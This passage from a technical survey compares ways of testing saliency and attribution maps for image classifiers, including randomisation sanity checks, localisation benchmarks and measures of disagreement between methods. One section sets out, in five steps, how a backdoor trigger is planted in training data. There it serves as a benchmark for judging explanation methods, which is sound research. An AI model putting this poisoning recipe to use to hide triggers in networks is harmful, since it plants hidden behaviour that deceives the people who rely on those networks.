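They explain the resemblance with a network that has one small filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. Suppose the filter has the random weights (−1, 2, −0.5) and the input is a single row of pixels with values 1, 1, 1, 1, 4, 4, 4, 4. Within the dark and bright stretches, the filter's output is positive (0.5 and 2), so it passes the ReLU. When the filter is centred on the last dark pixel, its output is −1 + 2 − 2 = −1, and the ReLU sets it to zero.

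A pixel's gradient is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to unblocked positions. That sum is 0.5 for both dark and bright pixels, except near the edge and the ends of the row. The three pixels around the edge each lose one weight from the sum, so their gradients are 1.5, −1.5 and 1. The map therefore marks the edge even though the filter has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues suggest, but do not prove, that something similar happens in deeper networks.

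### Similar maps can both be right

A method can also fail the test because the task is too simple. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) gives the example of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on an empty background. The digit is the only thing in the image, so a random network may also respond to it. An accurate method would then mark the digit for both the trained network and the random one.

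In causal terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the tester uses. Yona and Greenfeld therefore average the difference between the maps over several tasks t:

Λ(x) = Σ_t Pr(t | x) · [S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′)]

Here S is the map for image x, M_t is a network trained on task t, and M′ is a random network.

They then designed tasks on which trained and random networks should differ. In one, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one that belonged to a fixed group of classes. Guided backpropagation marked only the relevant photograph for the trained network but both for a random one, and so did the input gradient.

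This evidence consists of example maps rather than measured similarities, but it shows that guided backpropagation does not always ignore the weights. It doesn't show that the method is accurate on ordinary photographs. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test, when done carefully, may be too weak to distinguish between the existing methods.

Another of their experiments suggests a more demanding test. They added shapes to MNIST images and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Both networks are competent, so comparing them on the same image avoids the broken network that randomisation produces. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) had already called for less disruptive checks, after finding that a simple change let two existing methods pass.

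### What random top layers leave intact

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) started from a conflict between two tests. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse than the input gradient and integrated gradients in the randomisation test, but much better in a deletion test that replaced important regions of the image with blurred ones. Deletion tests have their own biases, so we can't tell from the conflict alone which test is wrong. Binder and colleagues found two faults in the randomisation test.

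One is the similarity measure. For matching patches A and B of two maps,

SSIM = [(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] · [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

where μ is a mean, σ² a variance, σ_AB the covariance, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. Two unrelated noise maps have a covariance of about zero, so their SSIM is close to zero as well. A method that returned fresh noise every time would therefore get one of the best possible scores. The gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives gradient maps part of the same advantage.

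The other fault is that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers unchanged. If those layers do not respond to grass, nothing computed from their output can depend on grass, so an accurate map must leave the grass blank before and after randomisation.

Strong activations also tend to stay important. If a group of activations contributes positively to a neuron with random weights, a group of the same size whose activations are each a fifth as strong has only about a 6% chance of contributing at least as much.

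Some networks also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of such a network, the new logits still correlated strongly with the old ones. An accurate map should therefore change only a little, so a larger change is not a sign of a better method. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to decide whether randomisation affects a map at all.

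### Attempts to repair the test

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two new versions of the randomisation test. The first averages the maps over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them. With this averaging, gradient maps looked much more similar before and after randomisation, which supports the view that noise had helped them in the original test.

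The second version drops similarity measures. It randomises the whole network and computes

(H_after − H_before) / H_before

where H is the entropy of a histogram of the attributions. A random network should produce a less orderly map, so a larger rise counts as better. However, a histogram does not record where the pixels are. If randomisation moved a map's marked region to the opposite corner without changing its values, the score would be zero.

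The explanations from all ten methods tested changed to some degree, so every method, including guided backpropagation, passed when the test was treated as pass-or-fail. The rankings changed a great deal between versions of the test. With the entropy version, guided backpropagation moved ahead of the input gradient, and random attributions sometimes ranked above Grad-CAM or one of the LRP variants.

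Hedström and colleagues also scored the tests themselves from 0 to 1, based on how well each test's results stayed stable under small disturbances and changed under large ones. One of the new versions scored higher than the original in all 16 comparisons, but no score exceeded 0.740, and the improvement on ImageNet was at most 0.051.

### What a pass and a fail establish

A method fails the test when it does not distinguish two particular networks by a particular measure. If the networks rely on different parts of the image, the method is no use for finding faults in what they learned. But a failure shows very little when the networks may rely on the same parts, as with MNIST, so the tester should check how much the network's output has changed before blaming the method.

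Passing the randomisation test shows only that the weights affect the map somehow. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) takes low similarity after randomisation as a sign that the marked regions are "indeed what the model sees", but unrelated noise would have a similarity at least as low.

### Explanations as statistical estimates

In 2009, researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the brain that appeared to predict emotional scenes, because it did not correct for the large number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) argues that many explanations of neural networks are similar artefacts. It proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against alternatives.

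The simplest alternative is that the finding would also appear in a random network. The tester chooses a statistic T for how well an explanation fits, computes it for the trained network and for B random ones, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks with T at least as high) / (B + 1)

Méloux and colleagues tried this on probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's internal activations. For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of the language model BERT did better than guessing, but none was significantly better than probes on 20 random versions of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers were significantly better than those on the random versions. With 20 random networks, the p-value cannot fall below 1/21, or 0.048, so even those results would not remain significant after correcting for testing a dozen layers.

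For attribution methods, they suggest that T could be the correlation between the attributions and the real effects of changing the input. But single-feature occlusion correctly gives the effect of removing each feature from any network, so T is 1 for the trained network and all the random ones, and p is 1. The test would therefore reject occlusion because it also explains random networks accurately. It makes more sense to test a specific finding, for example by setting T to the share of the map that falls on the road. A low p would then mean that training, not just the network's design, produced the emphasis on the road.

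Méloux and colleagues call the comparison with random networks "a very low bar". Their larger proposal is to state in advance which questions about the network the explanation should answer, what form it may take, and how to measure its errors. The best explanation is then the one with the smallest expected error. If several do equally well, the report should show that uncertainty instead of presenting one map. Bordt, Raidl and Von Luxburg (2025), in *Position*, likewise compare explanations to statistics that summarise a complicated function and need careful interpretation.

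Infidelity, a measure from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, fits this scheme. The questions are how much the output f changes when a change I is subtracted from the input x, and the error of a map φ is

Infidelity = E_I [(I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

The tester chooses how to draw the perturbation I, and this choice determines which method scores best. For tiny changes to single features, the input gradient has the lowest infidelity. For changes that set one feature at a time to zero, the occlusion map divided by the input has the lowest.

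### Stability

Sensitivity to the weights is desirable, but sensitivity to slight noise in the input usually is not, a distinction that Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, draw between their two groups of measures. If two nearly identical photographs get very different maps, users have reason to distrust both. The usual measures of stability consider inputs y within a small distance r of x:

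Maximum sensitivity = max over y of ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖

Average sensitivity = mean over y of ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖

Lower values are better for both measures. In practice, testers sample nearby inputs, which can miss the worst case. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) points out that the measures also depend on scale. Dividing every attribution by ten makes a method look ten times as stable, so maps need a common scale before they are compared.

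A constant map, such as one that gives every pixel the value 1, has zero sensitivity on both measures. Yeh and colleagues note that it is the optimal explanation by this standard, though it contains no information about the network or the input.

Instability can also be correct. In the three-feature model from earlier, s(x) = min(1, x1 + x2) + 0.1·x3, the first term reaches its ceiling when x1 + x2 = 1. Two inputs on either side of that point get these maps:

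| Method | At (0.5, 0.49, 1) | At (0.5, 0.51, 1) | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | (1, 1, 0.1) | (0, 0, 0.1) | 1.41 |
| Integrated gradients | (0.5, 0.49, 0.1) | (0.495, 0.505, 0.1) | 0.016 |

Both methods are accurate. The slope of the score changes abruptly at the ceiling, though the score itself does not, so a map of slopes must change abruptly too. Integrated gradients is more stable here because it attributes the change in score from a baseline to the input features, rather than measuring the slope at a single point.

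When the output itself jumps, integrated gradients and Shapley values have to change as well. Their attributions add up to the difference between the output and a baseline output, so with d features and a fixed baseline,

‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ ≥ |f(y) − f(x)| / √d

If a tiny change to a four-feature input moves the output by 1, the attribution map must change by at least 0.5. A map that changed less would be inaccurate for at least one of the two inputs.

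Averaging a method's maps over nearby inputs makes them more stable. Yeh and colleagues found that moderate averaging often lowered infidelity too, so stability and accuracy don't always conflict. Sarpong and Commey argue that the tension is between accuracy at one input and accuracy over its neighbourhood. At (0.5, 0.49, 1), averaging the gradients over noisy copies gives x1 and x2 a value of roughly 0.5 each. That describes the neighbourhood fairly well, but the slope at the input is 1.

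### Complexity

Complexity measures reward maps that concentrate on a few features, because people find these easier to take in. ADCC uses the average value of the map, but entropy is more common. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) turns the attributions into shares and takes their entropy:

Complexity = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ, with pᵢ = |φᵢ| / Σⱼ |φⱼ|

It is zero when one feature has all the importance and ln d when all d features have the same. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) measures sparseness with the Gini index, for which higher values mean a sparser map. With the absolute attributions sorted from smallest to largest, so that p₁ is the smallest share,

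Gini = 1 − 2 · Σ_k p_k · (d − k + 0.5) / d

At (1, 1, 1), the three-feature model's gradient map (0, 0, 0.1) has an entropy of 0 and a Gini index of 0.67, the best possible values for three features. The integrated gradients map (0.5, 0.5, 0.1) has an entropy of 0.93 and a Gini index of 0.24. The gradient map looks simpler because it leaves out x1 and x2, which supply most of the score. *GANMEX* reports a possible case of the same problem in real maps, where integrated gradients with a baseline of zero did well on sparseness, perhaps because it wrongly hid some key features.

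### Requirements for entry and grounds for ranking

A worthless method can score perfectly on all of these measures at once. For example, a method could use the network's weights to seed a random number generator, pick one pixel at random, and mark only that pixel for every image. Its map would almost always change when the weights change, never change with the input, and have an entropy of zero.

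When maps are supposed to show what a network learned, a method should therefore be included in the comparison only if its maps depend on the network's weights. The test should use a task on which the two networks ought to have different maps, and methods should not be ranked by how much their maps change.

Stability can be a second requirement where small changes in the input should not matter, for example when a clinic scans the same patient twice. This requirement should apply only where the network's output is also stable. Once a method meets it, lower sensitivity to small changes is a reason to prefer that method over another only if both answer the same question about equally accurately. The same is true of lower complexity, which makes a map easier to read but no more likely to be correct.

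## What can be learned from cases where the relevant evidence is known?

If a tester knows which parts of an input could have affected a network's output, a method that marks other parts is wrong. Such tests have exposed definite faults, but they have not produced a consistent ranking of methods. Grad-CAM was the best of seven methods at locating disease on chest X-rays but ranked last of ten on computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes.

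Such a test is useful only to the extent that we can be sure the network used the evidence the tester has in mind. When people mark the region by hand, there is no guarantee that the network used it.

### Regions marked by people

Localisation measures how much of a map's importance falls inside a region that someone has marked as relevant. In the *pointing game*, the tester takes the single pixel with the highest attribution and counts a hit if it lies inside the region:

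Accuracy = hits / (hits + misses)

For *overlap*, the tester turns the map into a region A by keeping the pixels above some threshold, and compares it with the marked region or box B:

Intersection over union = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Overlap scores and the pointing game are both common in medicine. For example, *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a mean overlap of 0.72 between Grad-CAM maps and radiologists' outlines of tumours on 912 lung scans, and a pointing game accuracy of 0.91.

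The pointing game and overlap are both unreliable even when the network uses the marked object. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, note that always pointing at the centre of a photograph does well in the pointing game. They also criticise overlap for favouring maps that cover the whole object. Suppose an object fills 100 pixels and the network relies on 30 of them. A map that marks exactly those 30 pixels has an overlap of 0.30, while a map that marks the whole object and 50 pixels of background has an overlap of 0.67.

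The more serious flaw is that a low score may mean that the map is wrong or that the network relied on something people didn't mark. The Grad-CAM map that marked a book instead of the greyhound beside it could be either case. A wrong map can also score high, for example if it marks the lung in an X-ray when the network relied on a hospital's stamp in the corner. Human markings therefore test plausibility, and they test faithfulness only if the network relied on what people marked.

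### Seven methods on chest X-rays

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022) compared seven methods with radiologists. The methods were Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, integrated gradients, LRP, occlusion, Eigen-CAM (a relative of Grad-CAM) and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with a reference value. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, such as an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung, on a test set of 668 X-rays. Three other radiologists separately outlined the same kinds of finding, and their agreement with the first two was the human benchmark.

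All seven methods did significantly worse than the human benchmark. The best combination overall, Grad-CAM on a DenseNet121 network, had 24.0% lower overlap and 29.4% lower pointing game accuracy than the radiologists, averaged over the ten findings. The gap in overlap was widest for lung lesions, at 76.2%, but for two other findings Grad-CAM's overlap was significantly higher than the radiologists'. Outlines are partly a matter of judgement, and even the radiologists' best average overlap, for enlarged hearts, was only 0.720.

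Small findings and those with complex shapes were the hardest to locate, perhaps partly because Grad-CAM stretches a grid of 14 by 14 cells over an image about 2,000 pixels wide. Localisation could be poor even when the network classified a finding well. The network ranked an X-ray with a pacemaker, tube or other device above one without 96.9% of the time, but Grad-CAM's overlap for these devices was only 0.163.

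The study also found that Grad-CAM's maps matched the outlines better when the network was more confident, with a rank correlation of 0.285 between confidence and overlap across all findings. This suggests that a Grad-CAM map is more likely to agree with a radiologist when the prediction is confident. However, the correlation compares images under a single method, so it cannot show which of the seven methods is better. For any one X-ray, the network's confidence is the same whichever method is used.

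The procedure may also have produced some of the correlation. For this analysis, the researchers blanked the map whenever the network's probability for a finding fell below a threshold, so an X-ray that showed the finding but got a low probability automatically had an overlap of zero. In the pointing game, where they did not blank any maps, confidence and accuracy were positively correlated for only four of the ten findings.

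### Grids with cells that cannot matter

Instead of guessing what a network used, a tester can limit what it is able to use. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, start from an existing test that joins four photographs of different classes into a 2 by 2 grid. The tester runs the network on the whole grid, computes a map for one of the four classes, and scores it by

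L = positive attribution in that class's cell / positive attribution in the whole grid

A map that spreads its attribution evenly over the four cells scores 0.25. The grids contained only photographs that the network had classified with a confidence of at least 0.99, which makes it likely that each class's evidence lies in its own cell but doesn't guarantee it. When a grid contained two breeds of dog, the features of one dog also affected the network's score for the other breed, so a map that marked both dogs could have been accurate.

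Their stricter version, DiFull, disconnects the cells, so the network processes each photograph separately and has a separate final classifier for each. Pixels in other cells cannot affect a classifier's score, whatever the network has learned, so any attribution to them is an error. The bottom-right cell contains a second photograph of the class in the top-left cell, which catches methods that mark anything typical of the class, whether or not it affected the score.

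Gradient-based methods such as integrated gradients were almost perfect, because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is exactly zero. Occlusion also did well. RISE gave noisy results for about half the images, because it assigns importance to pixels just for sharing a mask with important ones, as it did with x3 in the three-feature model.

Grad-CAM marked both photographs of the repeated class because it averages the gradient over all positions and multiplies the whole feature map by that average. Suppose a 2×2 feature map has the value 3 in the top-left and bottom-right cells, which both contain a dog, and 0 in the other two. The gradient of the top-left score is 1 in the top-left cell and 0 elsewhere, so the average is 0.25. Both dogs get 0.75, though only one affected the score. Layer-CAM, a variant that multiplies each position by its own gradient, gives the top-left dog 3 and the other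 dog 0.

How much this fault matters depends on the network. In an ordinary ResNet, the step after the last convolutional layer averages each feature map over all positions, so the gradient is the same at every position and Grad-CAM discards no information by averaging it. In networks that treat positions differently after that layer, such as the original VGG-16, averaging the gradient can make Grad-CAM's results misleading.

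A perfect score on DiFull also shows only that the attributions stayed inside the right cell. Random attributions within that cell would score just as well, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot show which pixels within a cell mattered.

### Comparing methods at the same layer

Rao and colleagues' other main finding concerns what each method explains. Integrated gradients usually goes all the way back to the pixels, while Grad-CAM stops at the last convolutional layer. If f_pre is the part of the network below some layer and f_explain the part above it, then

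f(x) = f_explain(f_pre(x))

Grad-CAM explains only f_explain, the part of the network that takes the activations f_pre(x) as input. This is easier than explaining the whole network, but a tester can apply any of the methods to f_explain.

On the ordinary grids, integrated gradients and input × gradient (which multiplies each input value by its gradient) localised poorly when applied at the pixels, but about as well as Grad-CAM when applied at the last convolutional layer. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage therefore came from the layer at which people usually apply it.

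Blurring also closed the gap on VGG11. Rao and colleagues blurred the pixel-level maps from integrated gradients with a filter 257 pixels wide, on grids 448 pixels wide, and the blurred maps localised better than Grad-CAM. Such a wide filter lets positive and negative noise cancel out, and the score only requires the remaining attribution to be in the right cell, so a high score does not show that the blurred map is accurate in its details.

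The network's design also affected this result. Blurring helped input × gradient on VGG11 but not on ResNet18, and adding batch normalisation (a type of layer that recentres activations) to VGG11 was enough to remove the benefit.

### Mosaics of several classes

Mosaic tests keep the network intact and rely on the photographs to separate the evidence. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, arrange two photographs of a target class and two of other classes in a 2 by 2 grid, in random positions. They extend an earlier measure, the Focus score, which is the share of positive attribution that falls on the target photographs. Their additions use negative attributions, which should fall on the other photographs. Treating attributions like the results of a classifier gives, for example,

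Precision (the Focus score) = TP / (TP + FP)

Specificity = TN / (TN + FP)

where TP and FP are the total positive attribution on the target photographs and on the others, and TN is the size of the negative attribution on the others. If a map puts +6 on the target photographs and +2 and −1 on the others, its precision is 0.75 but its specificity is only 0.33.

B-cos networks, which have explanations built into their design, had high precision, but their specificity was close to zero because their maps contain hardly any negative values. Methods that produce no negative values, such as Grad-CAM, can only be compared on precision.

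Fresz and colleagues also checked whether different mosaics rank the methods in the same order. They used Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random rankings. With a ResNet50, α for precision was 0.88 on mosaics of cats and sports cars and 0.71 on mosaics from all 1,000 ImageNet classes. With VGG11, it stayed below 0.6. So a ranking from a few mosaics is fairly dependable for some networks but not for others.

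On the ImageNet mosaics, they recommend LRP and SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, which they tested using KernelSHAP. But no method did well on every measure, and the rankings mostly changed between datasets. For ResNet50, the highest average specificity on ImageNet was below 0.6, and guessing would give 0.5.

The test assumes that evidence for a class lies in photographs of that class. Fresz and colleagues tested the limits of this assumption with two similar breeds of Swiss mountain dog, and precision fell sharply, as expected. They also point out that a method could get a perfect score by marking a single pixel in a target photograph, which would tell the user almost nothing.

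### A planted trigger

Another approach is to plant the evidence during training. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, use a backdoor, a hidden response that an attacker can build into a network through its training data. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Add a pattern, the trigger, to some of the training images and change their labels to a target class.
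2. Train the network on these images together with the clean ones, so that it learns to predict the target class whenever the trigger is present.
3. Add the trigger to a test image and compute the attribution map for the target class.
4. Replace the highest-ranked pixels with the same pixels from the clean version of the image.
5. Record how often the network still predicts the target class (the attack success rate, where lower is better) and how much of the trigger the replaced pixels covered (the trigger recall, where higher is better).

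The two versions of the test image differ only in the trigger, so any change in the label must come from the trigger. In some tests, the trigger changed the label of every image. Because the replacement pixels come from the original photograph, the test also avoids the black patches of an ordinary deletion test.

It is less certain that the network uses the *whole* trigger. If one corner of the pattern is enough to change the label, a map that marks only that corner is accurate but has low trigger recall. The attack success rate is a better measure here, since replacing the corner would restore the original label.

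Yang and colleagues used the benchmark to find out which settings suit each family of methods. They compared maps of the logit with maps of the probability, and signed attributions with absolute values:

| Methods | Logit or probability? | Signed or absolute values? |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM and FullGrad, which adds gradients from the network's bias terms | Probability was usually better | Little difference for Grad-CAM, mixed results for FullGrad |
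| Input gradient, SmoothGrad and Guided Grad-CAM | Mixed for attack success, but the logit located the trigger better | Absolute values were better on all datasets |
| Integrated gradients and three related methods | The logit was better | Absolute values helped less on datasets with darker images |

Wang and Wang found that probability maps highlight what distinguishes a class from competing classes. The Grad-CAM result fits this finding because the trigger is what distinguishes the class here. The choice between logit and probability mattered less on datasets with more classes.

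In the main comparison, on ResNet-18 networks, the gradient-based methods and the relatives of integrated gradients generally beat Grad-CAM and FullGrad. The gradient-based methods led on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and the relatives of integrated gradients led on a set of road signs. But the methods also had different targets, since Grad-CAM and FullGrad explained the probability and the rest explained the logit. Yang and colleagues also left out LRP and all masking methods. Detecting the trigger requires fine detail, so I would not expect the same order when the evidence is a large object.

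### Planted features and random labels

Adding a feature that always accompanies a label does not guarantee that a network will use it. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) examined a dataset of dogs and birds in which each kind of animal always had the same type of background. They found that a network trained on these images could reach high accuracy from the background alone, from the animal alone or from both, although earlier researchers had assumed that an accurate attribution map should mark only the background.

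Their solution is to make the original evidence less useful. For two classes, they keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise, and then add an artefact such as a watermark to the images that now have the positive label. Without the artefact, no network can be expected to exceed an accuracy of

p* = max(r, 1 − r)

At r = 0.5, everything else in the image is useless and p* is 0.5, so luck cannot plausibly explain a much higher accuracy. With 200 test images, the chance of getting at least 95% right by guessing is less than 10⁻⁴³.

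Researchers trained 100 ResNet-34 networks on photographs of similar bird species, using watermarks, blur, noise and changes in brightness or hue as artefacts. For the 70% of networks with accuracy above 95%, they measured the share of absolute attribution that fell in the altered region, which they expected to be close to 100%. SHAP did best, with an average of 69%, but random attributions would have reached about 40%, because the altered regions covered 40% of the image on average. The methods were no better at finding less visible artefacts, which are the ones developers most need help finding.

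The presence of a watermark was also easier to detect than its absence. A network can recognise the negative class by the missing watermark, so Zhou and colleagues counted the watermark's position as relevant for both classes. A test that counted only visible watermarks could reject an accurate map.

The strong guarantee applies to accuracy but not to every change in the score. Suppose the logit is 10·w + x, where w is 1 with a watermark and −1 without, and x is an irrelevant feature between −1 and 1. The network is always right because of w, but x still affects the logit. With a baseline of zero, the correct attributions at w = 1 and x = 1 are 10 and 1, so the watermark accounts for only 91% of the total. Some of the attribution outside the altered regions may therefore have been accurate.

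Zhou and colleagues applied the same idea to beer reviews. They assigned the labels at random, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The networks were more than 97% accurate, so they had to be using the articles. Their attention weights determine how much each word contributes to the representation of the text. Some researchers treat these weights as attributions. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received only 10.3% of the attention on average, so the weights were a poor guide to what these networks used.

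### Rendered scenes

With computer-generated images, the tester controls every object. Each image in CLEVR-XAI, the benchmark by Arras and colleagues, shows 3 to 10 coloured shapes on a plain grey surface and is paired with a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The relevant evidence should be on the sphere. Their network correctly answered 98.2% of nearly 40,000 questions about a single object.

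They scored each map in two ways. *Mass accuracy* is the share of attribution inside the object's outline. For *rank accuracy*, if the object covers K pixels, the tester takes the K highest-ranked pixels and calculates what share of them is on the object. These are the results for five of the methods, for all correct answers and for those about large objects:

| Method | Mass, all | Mass, large objects | Rank, all | Rank, large objects |
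|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Input gradient | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.55 |

LRP was best throughout, but the ranking of the other methods depended on object size. With large objects, the input gradient scored slightly higher than integrated gradients on mass accuracy, and Grad-CAM matched the input gradient on rank accuracy. Grad-CAM's poor results probably come largely from its coarse grid.

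The scores also depended on tuning. Arras and colleagues tried several variants of each method and reported the one that scored best on this benchmark. Integrated gradients scored best with the average colour of the images as its baseline, reaching a mass accuracy of 0.71. With a black baseline, a common default, it reached 0.27. Someone who applies these methods to ordinary photographs cannot tune them this way, because the relevant evidence is unknown.

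As on the X-rays, scores tended to be higher when the network was more confident. For predictions with confidence above 0.99999, LRP's mass accuracy rose from 0.85 to 0.90 and Grad-CAM's from 0.09 to 0.10, so LRP still ranked first and Grad-CAM last.

The evidence that the network used only the target object is good but incomplete. The background carries no information, and only the object shows its own colour. However, shadows fall outside the outlines and can reveal an object's shape. The network also compares pairs of positions, so other objects may affect its score. The best maps scored about as well on colour questions as on the others, and Arras and colleagues argue from this that the network mainly used the target object. This reasoning is partly circular, since it relies on the maps that the benchmark is supposed to test.

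### Parts that can be removed

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) generated 50,500 images of 50 imaginary bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. The tester can render the same bird without its beak and measure how much the network's logit falls, so there is no need to assume which features the network uses. The training set also includes birds with missing parts, labelled with every species that has the remaining parts, so the test images resemble ones the network was trained on.

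One test by Hesse and colleagues correlates the importance that a map gives to each part with the fall in the logit when that part alone is removed. These reference values are well grounded because they are measured on the tested network itself. But the test therefore judges every method by its agreement with single-feature occlusion. If a beak and a tail can each replace the other, like x1 and x2 in the three-feature model, removing either one alone leaves the logit unchanged. Both then get an importance of zero, and a method based on Shapley values loses points for dividing the credit between them. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the test assumes a simplified network that processes each part individually, and they include other tests that use sets of parts.

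A fully artificial setting gives the most control. *AttributionLab* (2023) uses such settings but concedes that they may seem primitive compared with real datasets and the networks trained on them. But even complete knowledge of a network does not determine a single correct attribution map, as the three-feature model showed.

Cases with known evidence are also well suited to testing quality measures, as Domeniconi and colleagues did with FunnyBirds in 2026. A measure that fails in these cases is hard to trust where the evidence is unknown.

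### Do the rankings carry over?

The methods' rankings often conflict across tests. Integrated gradients scored almost perfectly on the disconnected grids and did well on CLEVR-XAI, but Fresz and colleagues describe its results on mosaics as mostly random. LRP was among the best methods on both CLEVR-XAI and the ImageNet mosaics, but Grad-CAM generally beat it on chest X-rays.

Rankings of methods based on known evidence also conflict with rankings from other tests. Guided backpropagation failed the original randomisation test, which Grad-CAM passed, but it did far better than Grad-CAM on CLEVR-XAI. Arras and colleagues suspect that randomisation and retraining tests are too far removed from the original prediction to compare methods precisely. Their result shows that guided backpropagation can pick out the relevant object in at least one trained network, as Yona and Greenfeld had found with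 pairs of photographs.

There is even less evidence about transformers. The chest X-ray study, the backdoor benchmark, CLEVR-XAI and the tests with grids, mosaics and Zhou and colleagues' bird photographs all used convolutional networks to process the images. Adding batch normalisation to VGG11 changed one method's results, so there is little reason to assume that these rankings hold for a Vision Transformer.

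Developers can reduce this problem by running a similar test on their own kind of network and data. Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run, in which developers first train networks that are certain to use a known feature and then check whether the planned methods find it. A hospital worried about stamps on its X-rays would add stamps to its own images, randomise the labels as described above, and train the same type of network it intends to use. If a method misses the stamp in this test, the hospital should not trust it to find one in the real network.

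## Why do the methods, and the measures of their quality, disagree?

Attribution methods disagree mainly because they describe how the network responds to different changes in the input. Quality measures disagree partly because they test different statements about the network and partly because of measurement errors. Two methods can also get almost the same score and still give different explanations.

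### How often methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. All but one thought that attribution values from different methods were not comparable, because a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value are different quantities. They instead compared which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction.

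Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures of agreement between two maps:

- *Feature agreement* is the share of the top k features that both maps have in common.
- *Rank agreement* counts only the shared features that also hold the same position.
- *Sign agreement* counts only the shared features that also have the same sign.
- *Signed rank agreement* requires the same position and the same sign.
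- *Rank correlation* is Spearman's correlation between the two rankings of a chosen set of features.
- *Pairwise rank agreement* is the share of feature pairs that both maps put in the same order.

For the three-feature model s(x) = min(1, x1 + x2) + 0.1·x3 at (1, 0.5, 1), occlusion gives (0.5, 0, 0.1) and integrated gradients gives (0.67, 0.33, 0.1). Both rank x1 first, but occlusion ranks x3 second and integrated gradients ranks x2 second, so feature agreement for the top two is 0.5. Over all three features, the rank correlation is 0.5 and the pairwise rank agreement is 0.67.

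Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the input gradient, input × gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset that describes 4,937 criminal defendants by seven features, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for some defendants. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. On photographs, agreement varied greatly with the unit of attribution. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole segments of the image, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

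Some of the agreement in these figures would occur by chance. COMPAS has seven features, and two random rankings of them share 71% of their top five on average. A feature agreement of 0.75, which Krishna and colleagues use as the threshold for disagreement, is therefore barely better than chance on COMPAS. Rank agreement is much stricter because it counts only features that have the same position in both rankings. For the news texts, the top 11 words were about a quarter of the average text, and two random rankings would put only about 2% of them in the same position.

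In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 participants (12 of them from the interviews) pairs of conflicting maps for COMPAS predictions and told them to assume that the predictions were correct. Participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time when it was an option, and input × gradient 7.0% of the time. They mostly gave one of three reasons: the method had a better theory or a more recent paper (33%), the map matched their intuition (32%), or LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). None of these reasons involves checking the map against the network. Of the 14 participants who met such conflicts in their own work, half relied on personal rules of thumb and 36% had no clear way of deciding.

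### Each method fits a different neighbourhood

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that many attribution methods do the same thing over different sets of inputs. Each replaces the network f near the input x with a simpler function g, usually a linear one, and the weights of g are the explanation. The method picks

g* = argmin_g E_ξ [ℓ(f, g, x, ξ)]

where ξ is a random change to the input and ℓ is the mismatch between f and g on the changed input. The distribution of ξ defines the neighbourhood.

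| Method | Neighbourhood | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Vanishingly small noise added to the input | The gradient of f |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise added to the input | The gradient of f |
| Input × gradient | Copies of the input scaled by a factor close to 1 | The gradient of f |
| Integrated gradients | Copies of the input scaled by a factor between 0 and 1 | The gradient of f |
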